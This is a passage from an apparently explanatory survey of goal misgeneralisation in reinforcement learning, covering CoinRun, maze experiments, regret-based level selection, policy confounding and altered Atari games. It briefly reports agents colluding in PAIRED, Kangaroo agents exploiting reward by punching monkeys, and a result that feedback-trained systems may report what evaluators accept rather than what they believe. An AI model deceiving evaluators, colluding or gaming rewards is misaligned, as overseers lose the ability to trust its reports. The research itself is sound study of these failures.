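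Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices more systematically and found that agents usually favoured shape over colour. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that it had never seen. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, based on some of those choices, predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining clear-cut pairs.

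But the agents did not always favour shape over colour. An agent trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things, although one trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape. The agents used convolutional networks, which earlier research had found to favour shape, so a different architecture might produce different preferences.

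Earlier training affected the outcome too. In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises these values until the sum reaches a target. The full model allows for features that are easier to learn or easy to confuse, but a simplified calculation without these complications shows the main effect.

If the target is 1 and every feature starts at 0, an agent trained on red diamonds ends with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for diamond. If it next trains on red crosses, red already supplies half of the target, and training divides the missing half equally between red and cross. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.25 for cross and still 0.5 for diamond. It would therefore prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its most recent reward came from crosses. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents, where old preferences persisted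 and a feature that already predicted reward slowed the learning of a new one.

The order of the training stages mattered less than their content. On Brown and Young's measure of prediction error, random guessing scored 0.368 and their model scored 0.151. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, while one that used both stages but not their order scored 0.153. These results come from one algorithm and one architecture, with a single training run for each agent.

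### Varying the training levels

The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, drawing training levels at random from a wide range. It works if the range includes enough levels in which the two features do not occur together. The range does not always have to cover every possibility. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

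But the same approach worked less well in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

Adding more levels does not help either if they all share the same correlation. CoinRun's 100,000 levels varied in their obstacles and enemies, so the agent learned to handle those, but the coin's position never changed. Domain randomisation requires someone to identify the right feature to vary. If the important exceptions are rare, the agent may also spend most of its training on levels from which it learns nothing new about the goal.

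### Choosing levels by regret

Methods based on regret try to find the important exceptions automatically. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. For an agent that runs to the end, ignoring accidental pickups and scaling the coin's value to 1, regret is 0 in an ordinary level and 1 in a level with a moved coin. Its average regret is p, but its worst regret is 1 however small p is. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

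min_π max_θ [V*(θ) − V(π; θ)]

A policy's regret in level θ is V*(θ), the best possible return in that level, minus the return the policy gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the minimax optimum is zero regret, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level. The guarantee is somewhat weaker if the agent sees only part of the level.

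In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods for this search. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels. If 10 of 1,000 random levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner will have high regret in most of those 10. The adversary then replays them, so they make up much more than 1% of training.

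In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were exceptions, agents trained by domain randomisation still went to the corner, while every regret-based method produced agents that learned to find the cheese. The most successful combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, largely prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

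Researchers can calculate regret exactly in small mazes but rarely elsewhere. The practical alternative is to estimate it by taking the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracting its current average. If the agent has always done badly in a level, these figures are similar and the estimate is low, so the adversary may discard the level the agent most needs. This probably explains the main failure in the experiments, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in the key maze. High returns were rare in that maze's distinguishing levels because there were few chests to open.

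Other ways of choosing levels have similar problems. PAIRED, an early regret-based system, trained a second agent and estimated regret from the difference between the two agents' rewards, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agents unexpectedly learned to collude. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chose levels by "learnability", q(1 − q), where q is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, so it would also give no priority to a level in which the agent never reached the coin.

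In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve estimates of regret with a measure that is high when an agent reaches a promising position and then does worse than that position seemed to allow. The agent does not need to have previously done well in that level. They also designed a generator, DEGen, that builds each level as the agent explores it. The generator can then learn which additions caused difficulty, instead of receiving one score for the whole level.

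They tested both ideas in mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to unlock a door blocking the way to the goal. Few random mazes required the key. On 13 × 13 mazes, PLR did extremely poorly with two standard regret estimates but much better with the new one, and DEGen did best. DEGen's advantage was larger on 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, though training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

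This is promising for finding rare, difficult levels, but Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralisation. To avoid impossible levels, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which could also exclude levels that the agent fails only because it is pursuing a proxy goal.

Even perfect regret estimates would not help if the generator could not produce levels that break the correlation. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with no such levels, PLR had none to find, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created some. Their method also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels.

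For some goals, designers may be unable to meet that second condition. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that learns to answer questions from human feedback. The system could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answer that the evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators are right about every training question, both rules can earn full reward. The rules can give different answers to questions about things the evaluators cannot observe, but the evaluators cannot reliably reward honest answers to those questions. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour guarantees an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

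### Whether the agent made a mistake

The CoinRun agent trained on an ambiguous task and learned a rule that earned full reward. Only the designers knew that the coin mattered, so it may seem unfair to call the agent's behaviour an error. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say the training did not determine which feature earned the reward, so the failure was unavoidable if the algorithm's built-in preferences did not match the designers' intention.

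Most people who played CoinRun would guess that they were meant to collect the coin, because they know what coins are for in other games. An agent that had learned as much about the world might make the same guess. But that knowledge comes from outside the training levels, so the human guess doesn't show that the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its own experience. In the yellow line case, even a person could not have known whether the designers meant the colour or the shape. Langosco and colleagues count that case as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems.

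The objection that the test is unfair is weaker when training includes some exceptions. The corner maze with 1% exceptions was no longer ambiguous, because going to the cheese earned more reward than going to the corner, but agents trained by domain randomisation still went to the corner.

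## Correlations created by the agent's own policy

An agent can create a misleading correlation itself by behaving the same way every time. In CoinRun, by contrast, the correlation came from the training levels, which all had the coin at the right-hand end.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of the same colour as the signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other goal, and loses 0.1 points for every step.

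An untrained agent that wanders through the maze can reach any cell after either signal. Once the agent has learned the task, it might always go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then take the shortest path to the matching goal. As long as the two paths don't overlap, an agent on the upper path must have seen green. Its location then carries the same information as the signal, so the network can stop storing the signal without losing any reward.

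The habit fails if something pushes the agent off its path. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper cell to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that saw green may then end up where it has always headed for the purple goal, and if it relies on location alone, it will head for purple again.

Suau and colleagues call the missing skill out-of-trajectory generalisation, the ability to cope with routes that were possible in the original environment but that the agent doesn't normally take. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and fetches copies from the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead. A wet floor would test something different, because the robot has never driven on one.

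Unlike in CoinRun, exploration can break the correlation here, because a few random steps can take an agent that saw green onto the lower path.

### What the network can leave out

To define policy confounding, let s be the agent's full state, including any past observations that matter, and let Φ(s) be its state representation, the part that the network keeps. A representation is Markov if Φ(s) and the action are enough to predict the reward and the next representation in every possible state. It is π-Markov if this holds in the states that policy π visits, for the actions π takes there.

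In the maze, the smallest Markov representation is the initial signal and the current location. Under the settled policy, location alone is π-Markov from the first step on. An agent that never moved would need no information, since the same thing would happen to it at every step.

A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the probability of the next representation. The left-hand side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, someone sets the features in the representation from outside, and everything the representation omits can take any possible value. An agent that reaches the green goal under the settled policy always gets 1 point. If someone put the agent there, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be 1 or −1.

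Suau and colleagues proved that policy confounding occurs whenever a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. If the two sides of the inequality were always equal, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, visited or not. It would then be Markov, which is impossible because it lacks a variable that every Markov representation of its kind needs.

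An agent's habits can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another of their examples, an agent crosses a grid with penalty cells and sees both its location and the number of steps taken. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, the step count is enough to determine its location, so it could choose its moves from the step count alone. A single delay would then make it take every later turn too early.

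### How a settled policy removes the evidence

Some invented numbers show how the agent's data change as it improves. Take a cell on the upper path from which the agent can still reach either goal, and suppose that both signals are equally common. Under random actions, half of the visits to this cell follow a green signal. Under the settled policy, all of them do. If 80% of the visits in the training data come from the settled policy and 20% from random actions, the share is

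0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The table compares an agent that uses only location, and therefore always chooses the green goal here, with one that also remembers the signal. The comparison ignores step penalties.

| Source of the visits | Share with a green signal | Average reward using location only | Average reward using the signal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% settled policy, 20% random actions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
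| Settled policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a share w of the visits comes from the settled policy, forgetting the signal results in a loss of 1 − w. The agent makes exceptions to the correlation rarer as it gets better at the task, whereas in CoinRun the designers decided how many levels broke the correlation.

This calculation doesn't show that a network will forget the signal, because remembering it doesn't reduce the reward either. Suau and colleagues suggest that a network may lose information it no longer needs when most of its training data come from the same few routes. They would not expect this while the policy is still changing a lot. Experiments are needed to show whether it happens in practice.

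### Three small worlds

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in the Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds, with 10 random seeds for each result. In one of these, Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It cannot see whether it has the key, so it must remember where it has been. In training it starts near the key, and once it has learned the best route, it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key.

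The third world, Diversion, involves no memory. The agent sees its column and its row at every step, but its best route stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. The test forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three worlds, the PPO agents' test results improved at first and then got worse as the agents committed to one route, while their training results remained good. The DQN agents were still performing optimally in both training and test long after they had settled on a policy.

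The decline is more informative than the final failure because it shows that the agents had partly learned to handle the other routes and then got worse at it. An agent that had never learned to handle them would have done badly in the test all along.

To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues changed only the signal's colour in the PPO agent's memory and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it no longer had an effect there, but its effect at the starting cell had grown. The agent was using the signal to choose a path and then relying on its own location.

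DQN's advantage came from its replay memory, which contained steps from many earlier policies. A memory of 100,000 steps kept enough variety for the agent to pass the test in the Frozen T-Maze, but the agent's test performance declined when the memory held only 10,000. The memory discards its oldest steps first, so a small one soon contains little except steps from the agent's most recent policies. Off-policy learning alone therefore does not protect an agent from the correlations its own policy creates.

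Continued exploration helped too. In the original experiments, DQN's exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0 over 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues kept it at 0.1 instead, DQN passed the Frozen T-Maze test even with the small memory. PPO also stayed successful there when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. Adding randomness also worked in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Figures that Suau (2025) later calculated for a similar corridor in *Breaking Habits* suggest why. An agent near the door already has the key 83% of the time even if it moves left and right at random, and 99.9% of the time if it takes the best action in 90% of its moves. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of choices with random ones makes about 10% of moves wrong. At that rate, the agent rarely reaches the door without the key, because it would have to make several wrong moves in a row.

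### Why this does not contradict the theory of online learning

Schulte and Poupart argue that an online agent's data contain no hidden confounders, because the agent is aware of the causes of its own actions. The Frozen T-Maze agent gathers all its own data, so it looks like a counterexample.

But their Lemma 1 applies only when the learner takes into account every direct cause of the action. In the maze, the agent's full history includes the signal, so the lemma applies to an agent that uses its full history.

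An agent that kept a separate table entry for every history would have one entry for "green signal, now on the lower path" and another for "purple signal, now on the lower path". Experience on one path could not overwrite what it had learned about the other. A neural network can merge these cases, and the lemma does not guarantee that it will keep them separate.

The two theories also apply the do-operator to different things. Schulte and Poupart apply it to the agent's action in a given situation, whereas Suau and colleagues apply it to the features that the network uses to recognise the situation. Once the settled agent acts on location alone, it can still estimate the action's effect correctly for its usual visits. Choosing the green goal from the upper path earns 1 point, because the agent gets there only after a green signal. The ice changes which signals lead to that location, so the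 estimate no longer applies.

A network that drops a variable can reintroduce confounding between actions and rewards. Suppose an agent used to remember the signal and always chose the matching goal from a junction where both paths met. In its stored data, every choice of either goal would have earned 1 point. If its network now keeps only the location, both actions will seem to earn 1 point every time. But if the agent chose green regardless of the signal, it would win half the time and lose half the time, for an average of 0. The signal influenced both the choice and the reward, so it became a hidden confounder when the network dropped it.

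In this invented case, the agent is like the hockey coach who learns from players' shots without knowing who was injured, except that the agent once had the missing information. The policies formally satisfy observation-equivalence because the program's inputs have not changed, but the learner can no longer use one of those inputs, which is enough to invalidate the estimate.

### How the advantage function can help

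Some of PPO's trouble may come from a detail of how it updates the policy. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change the probability of an action in proportion to a score. The score could be the action's Q-value, but PPO normally uses the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than expected:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

The usual reason for subtracting V is to make the updates less noisy. Suau showed that it can also counteract policy confounding. In his analysis, Q reflects the full state because it comes at least partly from the returns the agent actually received. V is an average over all the states that the network treats as the same. His Theorem 1 rewrites the advantage as

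A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The first factor is small for common pairs and large for rare ones.

The cell from the table, where 90% of visits follow a green signal, shows the effect. Suppose the network uses only location and the agent almost always chooses the green goal. The expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the advantage is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for a visit after a green signal and 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for a visit after a purple signal. Over 1,000 visits, the advantages total 180 for the 900 successes and −180 for the 100 failures, so they cancel. With Q-values as the score, the totals would be 900 and −100, so the successes would outweigh the failures.

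Suau's own figures for Key2Door show the same pattern. As the agent's chance of taking the best action rises from 50% to 90%, the advantage of moving towards the door falls from 0.305 to 0.006 with the key and from −0.695 to −0.994 without it. The Q-values stay at 1 and 0, respectively.

This would make no difference if the agent could calculate the exact policy gradient, which is the average update over everything that might happen under its policy. V is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the action probabilities add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting V cancel out on average.

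Real agents estimate the gradient from a limited batch of experience. A batch might contain visits to a cell after a green signal and none after a purple one. If the updates use Q-values, every successful visit makes the agent more likely to choose the green goal from that cell, whatever the signal. By the time the agent reaches the cell after a purple signal, it may hardly ever try the other goal. If the updates use advantages, successes that the agent already expects change the policy only slightly, so the agent is less likely to develop a habit of ignoring the signal there.

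Suau tested this with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, in the same three worlds, again with 10 seeds. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both training and testing, while those trained on Q-values did badly in testing. REINFORCE gave similar results. Larger batches helped PPO agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, presumably because they included more of the rare cases, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

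These results seem to conflict with *Bad Habits*, where PPO failed although it was already using advantages. Suau attributes the failure to normalisation, which most versions of PPO use to rescale the advantages within each batch so that their typical size is always the same. If a batch contains only routine successes with tiny advantages, normalisation makes those advantages large again. In Key2Door, PPO did badly in the test with normalisation and well without it, which supports this explanation.

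The benefit may not come only from the weighting in Theorem 1. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using various equally short routes, whereas those trained on Q-values settled on one route for each signal. More varied routes would themselves have made it more useful for the network to retain the signal. The theorem also does not hold as stated if a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation. Suau does not claim that the method guarantees a causal representation or would work in more complex environments.

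### When the policy changes but the representation does not

An incomplete representation can also cause problems without any outside disturbance. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a "confounding policy update", in which a change in the agent's own behaviour makes a previously adequate representation inadequate.

In their example, with numbers filled in, an agent reaches situation B 90% of the time and situation C 10%. Its usual action has almost the same value in both, so the network treats them as one situation. Another action earns 2 points in B but loses 20 in C. If the agent tries that action 1% of the time, it will try it about nine times in B and once in C over 1,000 attempts at the task.

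The agent may therefore see several gains before its first loss. If it switches to the new action without learning to tell B from C, its average reward will be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is worse than before. The new action is the right choice in B, but the agent can no longer choose it there without also choosing it in C.

Delgrange and colleagues propose smaller policy updates. Their method keeps the new probability of each action between 2 − C and C times the old one, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C at 1.1, no action can become more than 10% more or less likely in one update. They also train the network to predict rewards and what happens next, which encourages it to separate situations that have different consequences. Their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO on a set of 57 Atari games, but game scores don't show whether it avoided confounding or improved for some other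 reason.

### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their grid worlds to expose policy confounding, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings. They interpret several earlier findings in more complex environments as examples of it, but the evidence is mixed because some of the reported failures have other possible explanations.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that learned to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agents trained on 47 levels, with rewards for moving forwards, and then played 11 new ones. The researchers mapped which parts of the screen most influenced an agent, and the maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

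If an agent plays a level the same way every time, it can tell from the timer how far it has got and therefore what to do next. On a new level, the same time corresponds to different obstacles. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard, which includes the timer, during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Covering the scoreboard therefore improved scores by only about a tenth.

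The maps also highlighted clouds and other background objects. These are less convincing examples of policy confounding, because the game moves the background backwards whenever Sonic moves forwards, whatever the agent's policy.

Song and colleagues call both cases observational overfitting, meaning that an agent relies on features of its observations that have nothing to do with how the environment works. They model an observation as a combination of two parts, one that represents the state the same way on every level and one that represents it differently on each level. With only one training level, a policy can use either part, or any weighted mixture of the two, and do equally well.

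They tested this in a simple linear control problem with 100 inputs that were consistent across levels and, by default, 1,000 that were level-specific. Adding more level-specific inputs widened the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Adding layers to the network narrowed the gap, even though the extra layers did not let it represent any new policies. The gap therefore depended on how the network learned as well as on its inputs.

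A more dramatic example comes from *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), which trained 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot and then had them take over from one another in the middle of a run. Each takeover started from a position in one of the first agent's best runs, so a skilled controller could clearly have continued. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own positions and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents.

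Each agent had found its own way of balancing, usually by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, and could not recover from another agent's posture. The problem was much smaller for a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over. Its average failure rate was at most about 10% for every combination of algorithms.

Agents trained with two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the same difficulty. In Humanoid, they failed 38.0% and 60.5% of the time, respectively, when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. A replay memory contains only the agent's own past experience, so it won't include another agent's posture if none of the agent's earlier policies used it. These failures therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that a replay memory prevents policy confounding.

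It is also unclear how much of this failure is due to misleading correlations. The positions that different agents reached hardly overlapped, so an agent might have fallen simply because it had no experience of anything similar. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, Suau and colleagues could show that the agent had used the right information and later stopped using it.

Lan and colleagues reduced the problem by sometimes restarting SAC agents from states they had reached earlier in training, favouring those whose estimated return was now low. The humanoid agents' failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no increase in total training steps. Restarting intervenes on the state, because the agent's current policy no longer determines where it begins. Such restarts are easy in a simulator but much harder with a real robot.

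Older Atari experiments show how well an agent can play by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. The standard Atari simulator was originally deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared DQN with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. The comparison covered five games, with and without "sticky actions", which give the simulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

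| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the deterministic games, but its scores collapsed when sticky actions made the results of its actions unpredictable. DQN's scores barely changed. This shows that DQN can learn these games without relying on a fixed sequence of actions, but not that it avoids relying on one in deterministic games, because the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them.

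A fairer test would train an agent without randomness and add some afterwards. Machado and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hausknecht and Stone that came closer to this, using neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Across 61 Atari games, networks that had memorised their moves did significantly worse when the researchers added mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the added randomness.

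## What Atari agents do when the game is changed

Atari games are a good place to look for shortcuts because agents play many of them better than most people and researchers can alter the games after training. Researchers train an agent on the ordinary game until it scores well, then change one thing and let the agent play the new version without further training. If the score collapses, the agent may have relied on whatever changed.

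A test for shortcuts should change the game without making it harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier tests mostly used harder versions, in which even a player who used no shortcuts might lose points. They looked instead for simplifications, which they define as changes that leave people playing at least as well as before.

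HackAtari is a collection of altered Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. For example, in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the ten cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. The collection began with 50 variations of 16 games (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024, *HackAtari*) and grew to more than 224 variations of 33 games a year later.

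### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer controls the agent's opponent, moving its paddle towards the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore return the ball by lining up its own paddle with either one. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

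This correlation is part of the game, like the position of the coin in CoinRun. When the opponent misses the ball, the agent scores and the point ends, so the agent has no shot to return.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot takes a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree then chooses the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

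To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The SCoBots and the ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the objects a SCoBot could use. The resulting agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the ball provides enough information to play the game.

Another variation keeps the opponent in view. HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball is heading towards the agent and lets it move again once the agent has returned the ball. This should not make the game harder for an agent that watches the ball. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. Random play scored −20.6.

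### Why scores and importance maps can miss it

Researchers cannot detect this shortcut from the score in the ordinary game, because an agent that watches the paddle wins as many points as one that watches the ball. They therefore often use importance maps, also called saliency maps, like those that highlighted the scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for PPO and DQN agents playing Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that understood the game.

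But a map shows which parts of the screen matter, not how the agent uses them. Suppose an agent uses the ball to predict when it will arrive and the opponent's paddle to predict the ball's height on arrival. Its map could look the same as that of an agent that predicts both from the ball and watches the opponent only to aim its return.

Maps can also give quite different impressions of different agents. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that beat the computer over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little except its own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. A map can suggest that an agent does this, but testing it requires changing the game.

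### Results for 17 games

Blüml and colleagues tested six deep learning algorithms: DQN, three algorithms derived from it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. Training included sticky actions, so the agents could not have relied on a fixed sequence of moves.

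The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 rounds of play for each version. Every algorithm did significantly worse on the variations as a whole than on the original games. The researchers also tested people on one variation of each of 15 games. The table shows average scores before and after the change for seven of those 15 games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
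| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
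| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, a change people often don't notice, cut DQN's score by almost nine tenths. Even IMPALA, which handled the changes best of the six, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

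Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but their results are more varied. PPO lost much less than DQN when the shields moved, and IMPALA was hardly affected by the stationary opponent in Pong. Some changes raised scores. When some enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. So two agents can do well at the same game while depending on different things.

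It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest it may be because IMPALA corrects for old data, trains on many copies of the game or updates its policy more smoothly, but they did not test these explanations separately.

### How fair the human comparison is

The researchers recruited people online, and 160 completed the study. After excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, they analysed the results of 128 people, about eight or nine per game. Elsewhere the paper gives this number as 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

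The comparison measures how much each player's score changed, not who played better. To calculate the change, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of random play on the same version of the game. In Pong, DQN's lead over random play fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 86%. The lead of the human players, who were beginners with a lot of room to improve, rose from 5.4 points to 8.4, an improvement of 55%. Even so, the people were less than three points ahead of DQN on the changed game, and IMPALA was far ahead of both.

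Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because everyone played the original game first. People had 15 minutes to get used to the new version, while the agents could not learn from it. People may also have been warned about the change, since a sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped." People also know from everyday life that a parked car will not run them over.

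Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and the researchers expected that people would not. The results therefore show that such variations exist in many games, but not how badly an agent would do after a typical change.

These problems weaken the claim in the paper's title more than they weaken the evidence for shortcuts. That evidence needs the human results only to show that a change did not make the game harder, and in most games they do.

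### What else could cause a drop

Training new agents on the changed game is another way to check its difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues did this in their first HackAtari experiments, which used PPO and a much shorter training run of 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
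| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

PPO could learn the changed versions of the first four games about as well as the originals, so the changes had not made the games much harder for it. The original agents' low scores must therefore come from what they had learned. But an agent can learn something unsuitable for a new version without making a causal error.

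In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey, but an agent can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. If the monkeys are removed, an agent that has learned to do this earns nothing. Punching monkeys did produce the points, so this is a reward exploit rather than a shortcut. PPO scored zero even when it trained without monkeys, probably because it never got far enough to find any other reward. SCoBots completed the level when Delfosse and colleagues gave them an extra reward for getting closer to the joey.

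In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents trained on only one maze layout, so there was little reason to expect them to navigate another. A policy that settles on one route also gathers little experience of the rest of the maze. The agents did not learn general navigation, but their low scores alone do not show that they mistook a correlation for a cause. People also did worse in the new maze.

The stopped cars in Freeway raise a different problem. In the original game the cars move, so it is sensible to wait for one to pass. An agent that follows this rule may wait forever in front of a stopped car, even though the rule was based on a real feature of the original game. This could explain why DQN scored zero, but nobody has shown that it does.

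Failures after colour changes are ambiguous too. When the player's boxer turns red, the network receives a combination of pixel values it has never processed. It may have learned to recognise its boxer by brightness, which would be a shortcut, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its calculations. Colour changes hardly affect agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, which shows that appearance caused the problem but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

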